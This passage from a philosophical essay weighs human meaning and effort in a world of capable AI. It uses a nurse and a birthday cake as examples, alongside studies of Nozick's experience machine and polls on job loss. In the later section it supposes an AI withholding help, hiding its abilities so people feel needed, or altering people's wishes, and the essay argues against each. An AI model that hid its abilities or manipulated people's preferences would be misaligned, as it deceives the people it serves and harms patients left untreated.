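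De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the life they are used to. If people cared only about contact with reality, the prisoners should have wanted to leave too. More of the artists should have wanted to leave if pleasant experience were all that mattered. The groups were small and the students risked nothing by their answers, but the result weakens Nozick's case, because refusing to enter the machine may show attachment to one's present life more than a love of reality.

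However, later studies tend to support Nozick. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the original machine, 53% would take a pill with a similar effect on their experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities instead. In a 2021 study by Kelly Inglis, only 5.3% thought it would be good if everyone were connected to a machine that produced pure pleasure.

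All of these people live with bills and illness, so they might choose differently under abundance. The prisoners' answers suggest that the machine should lose some of its appeal as real life improves, because few people want to return to an awful reality. The popularity of the pill that improves abilities suggests that people welcome a great deal of help as long as they are still the ones who act, which is useful for anyone designing an AI to know.

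### What people expect to lose

Polls show that people fear becoming unnecessary, though not how strong that fear is. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. In other polls, Americans strongly preferred well-paid jobs to income support from the government. Teslo concludes that people fear losing agency, status and belonging as well as wages, and that a promise to cure cancer doesn't address this. A long and comfortable life may not be worth having if it makes most people permanently unnecessary.

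People may also prefer jobs to a government income because voters can cut the income, so they don't trust it to last. A nurse who says she would rather have her job than a cheque may value the purpose her work gives her, or she may worry that the cheque will stop. Pollsters could separate the two motives by asking about an income that nobody could ever take away.

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is more relaxed. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) He argues that only a minority find their work meaningful, and that many of the rest enjoy the company but not the tasks. A better version of village life could keep the company and drop the tedium. Particular meanings, such as what was at stake in a public row five years ago, fade all the time, and new ones replace them. This is a fair reply to the fear that all meaning will vanish, but it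 is less help to the minority who love their work, who may include the nurse.

In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts the opposite problem for people alive today. He expects the stakes to be so dramatic that people will have more meaning than they can cope with, and says he is working harder because of AI. He and Bostrom could both be right, because Cowen is describing the years of transition and Bostrom the world after it.

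Other critics think Bostrom should have asked about beings less like us. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book is about how people much like Bostrom would want to live, with little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many past societies prized. Hanson expects the values of the future to be at least as strange as its technology. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, objects that once humans could change themselves, they would want to, and would not keep the desires that evolved on the African savanna for long.

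Bostrom acknowledges that human nature would become fully malleable. The critics are probably right that a mature civilisation won't share his worries about purpose. But developers have to give an AI its target before then, and it will learn the wishes of people like the nurse. Those people would also decide which of their desires to change first.

### An AI and the wish that effort should matter

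The polar explorer Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, after hauling his sledges by hand for much of the way, and found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier with dogs. The philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls the story in Life & Letters (2026), in an essay about growing up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. Scott's effort was just as great as if he had arrived first, but reaching the Pole was no longer a discovery.

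Much the same could happen on the nurse's ward. Suppose that, of ten patients, nine recover if she looks after them and five recover if nobody does. Her work then leads to four more recoveries. But if an AI would cure all ten in her absence, her work leads to one fewer, even if the AI never treats anyone. She can still truly say that she nursed nine people back to health, although nobody needed her to, just as a lifeguard who pulls out a swimmer has saved him even if a second lifeguard was ready to dive in.

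People who want their effort to matter want at least two things. They want to do the work themselves, and they want the result to depend on them. An AI can respect the first wish by letting them do it, but it can't grant the second, because the result stopped depending on them once the AI could help.

Preference data is likely to hide both. Suppose the nurse needs a birthday cake for her daughter. A bought cake is worth 10 points to her. One she bakes herself is worth only 6 as a cake, but having made it is worth another 8. Baking takes an evening, and while she is working double shifts, a free evening is worth 10. Baking then comes to 6 + 8 − 10 = 4 points, so she buys the cake. Once she has evenings to spare, baking is worth 14 points and buying is still worth 10, so she would rather bake. An AI that had watched her buy cakes for years would still buy one for her. Raters who are short of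 time may similarly teach assistants to do jobs for people whenever they prefer a finished job to help with doing it.

One response would be to build an AI that withholds help so that people have something to do. This is reasonable when the person has asked for it and nobody else is harmed, as when a chess teacher won't say what the best move is. It would be monstrous on the ward, because the nurse's work would matter again only if the AI were willing to let five patients stay ill when she didn't come in. She couldn't want that and also care about her patients. If the AI hid its abilities, she would feel needed, but the need would be fake, like the experiences Nozick's machine produces. Even if people want some scarcity, that wouldn't justify withholding help here, because the patients never agreed to stay ill to provide it.

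An AI that offers help and lets people refuse does better with the cake, because she can say no and get her 14 points. But she has to keep saying no. Someone with a 1% chance of giving in on any day has a 97% chance of giving in at least once in a year, and for some projects giving in once is enough to spoil them. She could tell the AI in advance not to mention cakes, or her half-finished novel, until she raises the subject. The AI could also teach her to bake better and leave the baking to her, which is the sort of help that most people in Hindriks and Douven's study welcomed.

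There are also limits to refusing AI help. A person can turn down help with a cake, but she can't refuse treatment on behalf of a patient who would rather be cured by a machine. If an AI really is the better parent, people will question whether a mother may refuse its help on behalf of her daughter.

The remaining option is for an AI to change the wish, so that she no longer minds whether anyone needs her. Her regret would disappear, and so would our evidence that something had gone wrong, as happens whenever an AI removes a want instead of satisfying it. If Chapman is right, many people will lose the wish anyway as they find other things to care about. That seems acceptable when it happens slowly and they can notice it and object. An AI could introduce her to a choir or a new language without altering her brain. It should alter her brain only if she asks, and even then not in the week after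 the ward closes.

Offering the nurse help on terms she has set seems the best of these policies, but it doesn't restore her role on the ward. The patients might, because some of them may prefer a nurse who is slower than the machine but knows their grandchildren's names. As long as they do, they need her in particular. The AI can't create that preference for her sake without manipulating them, but it can make sure they know she is available.
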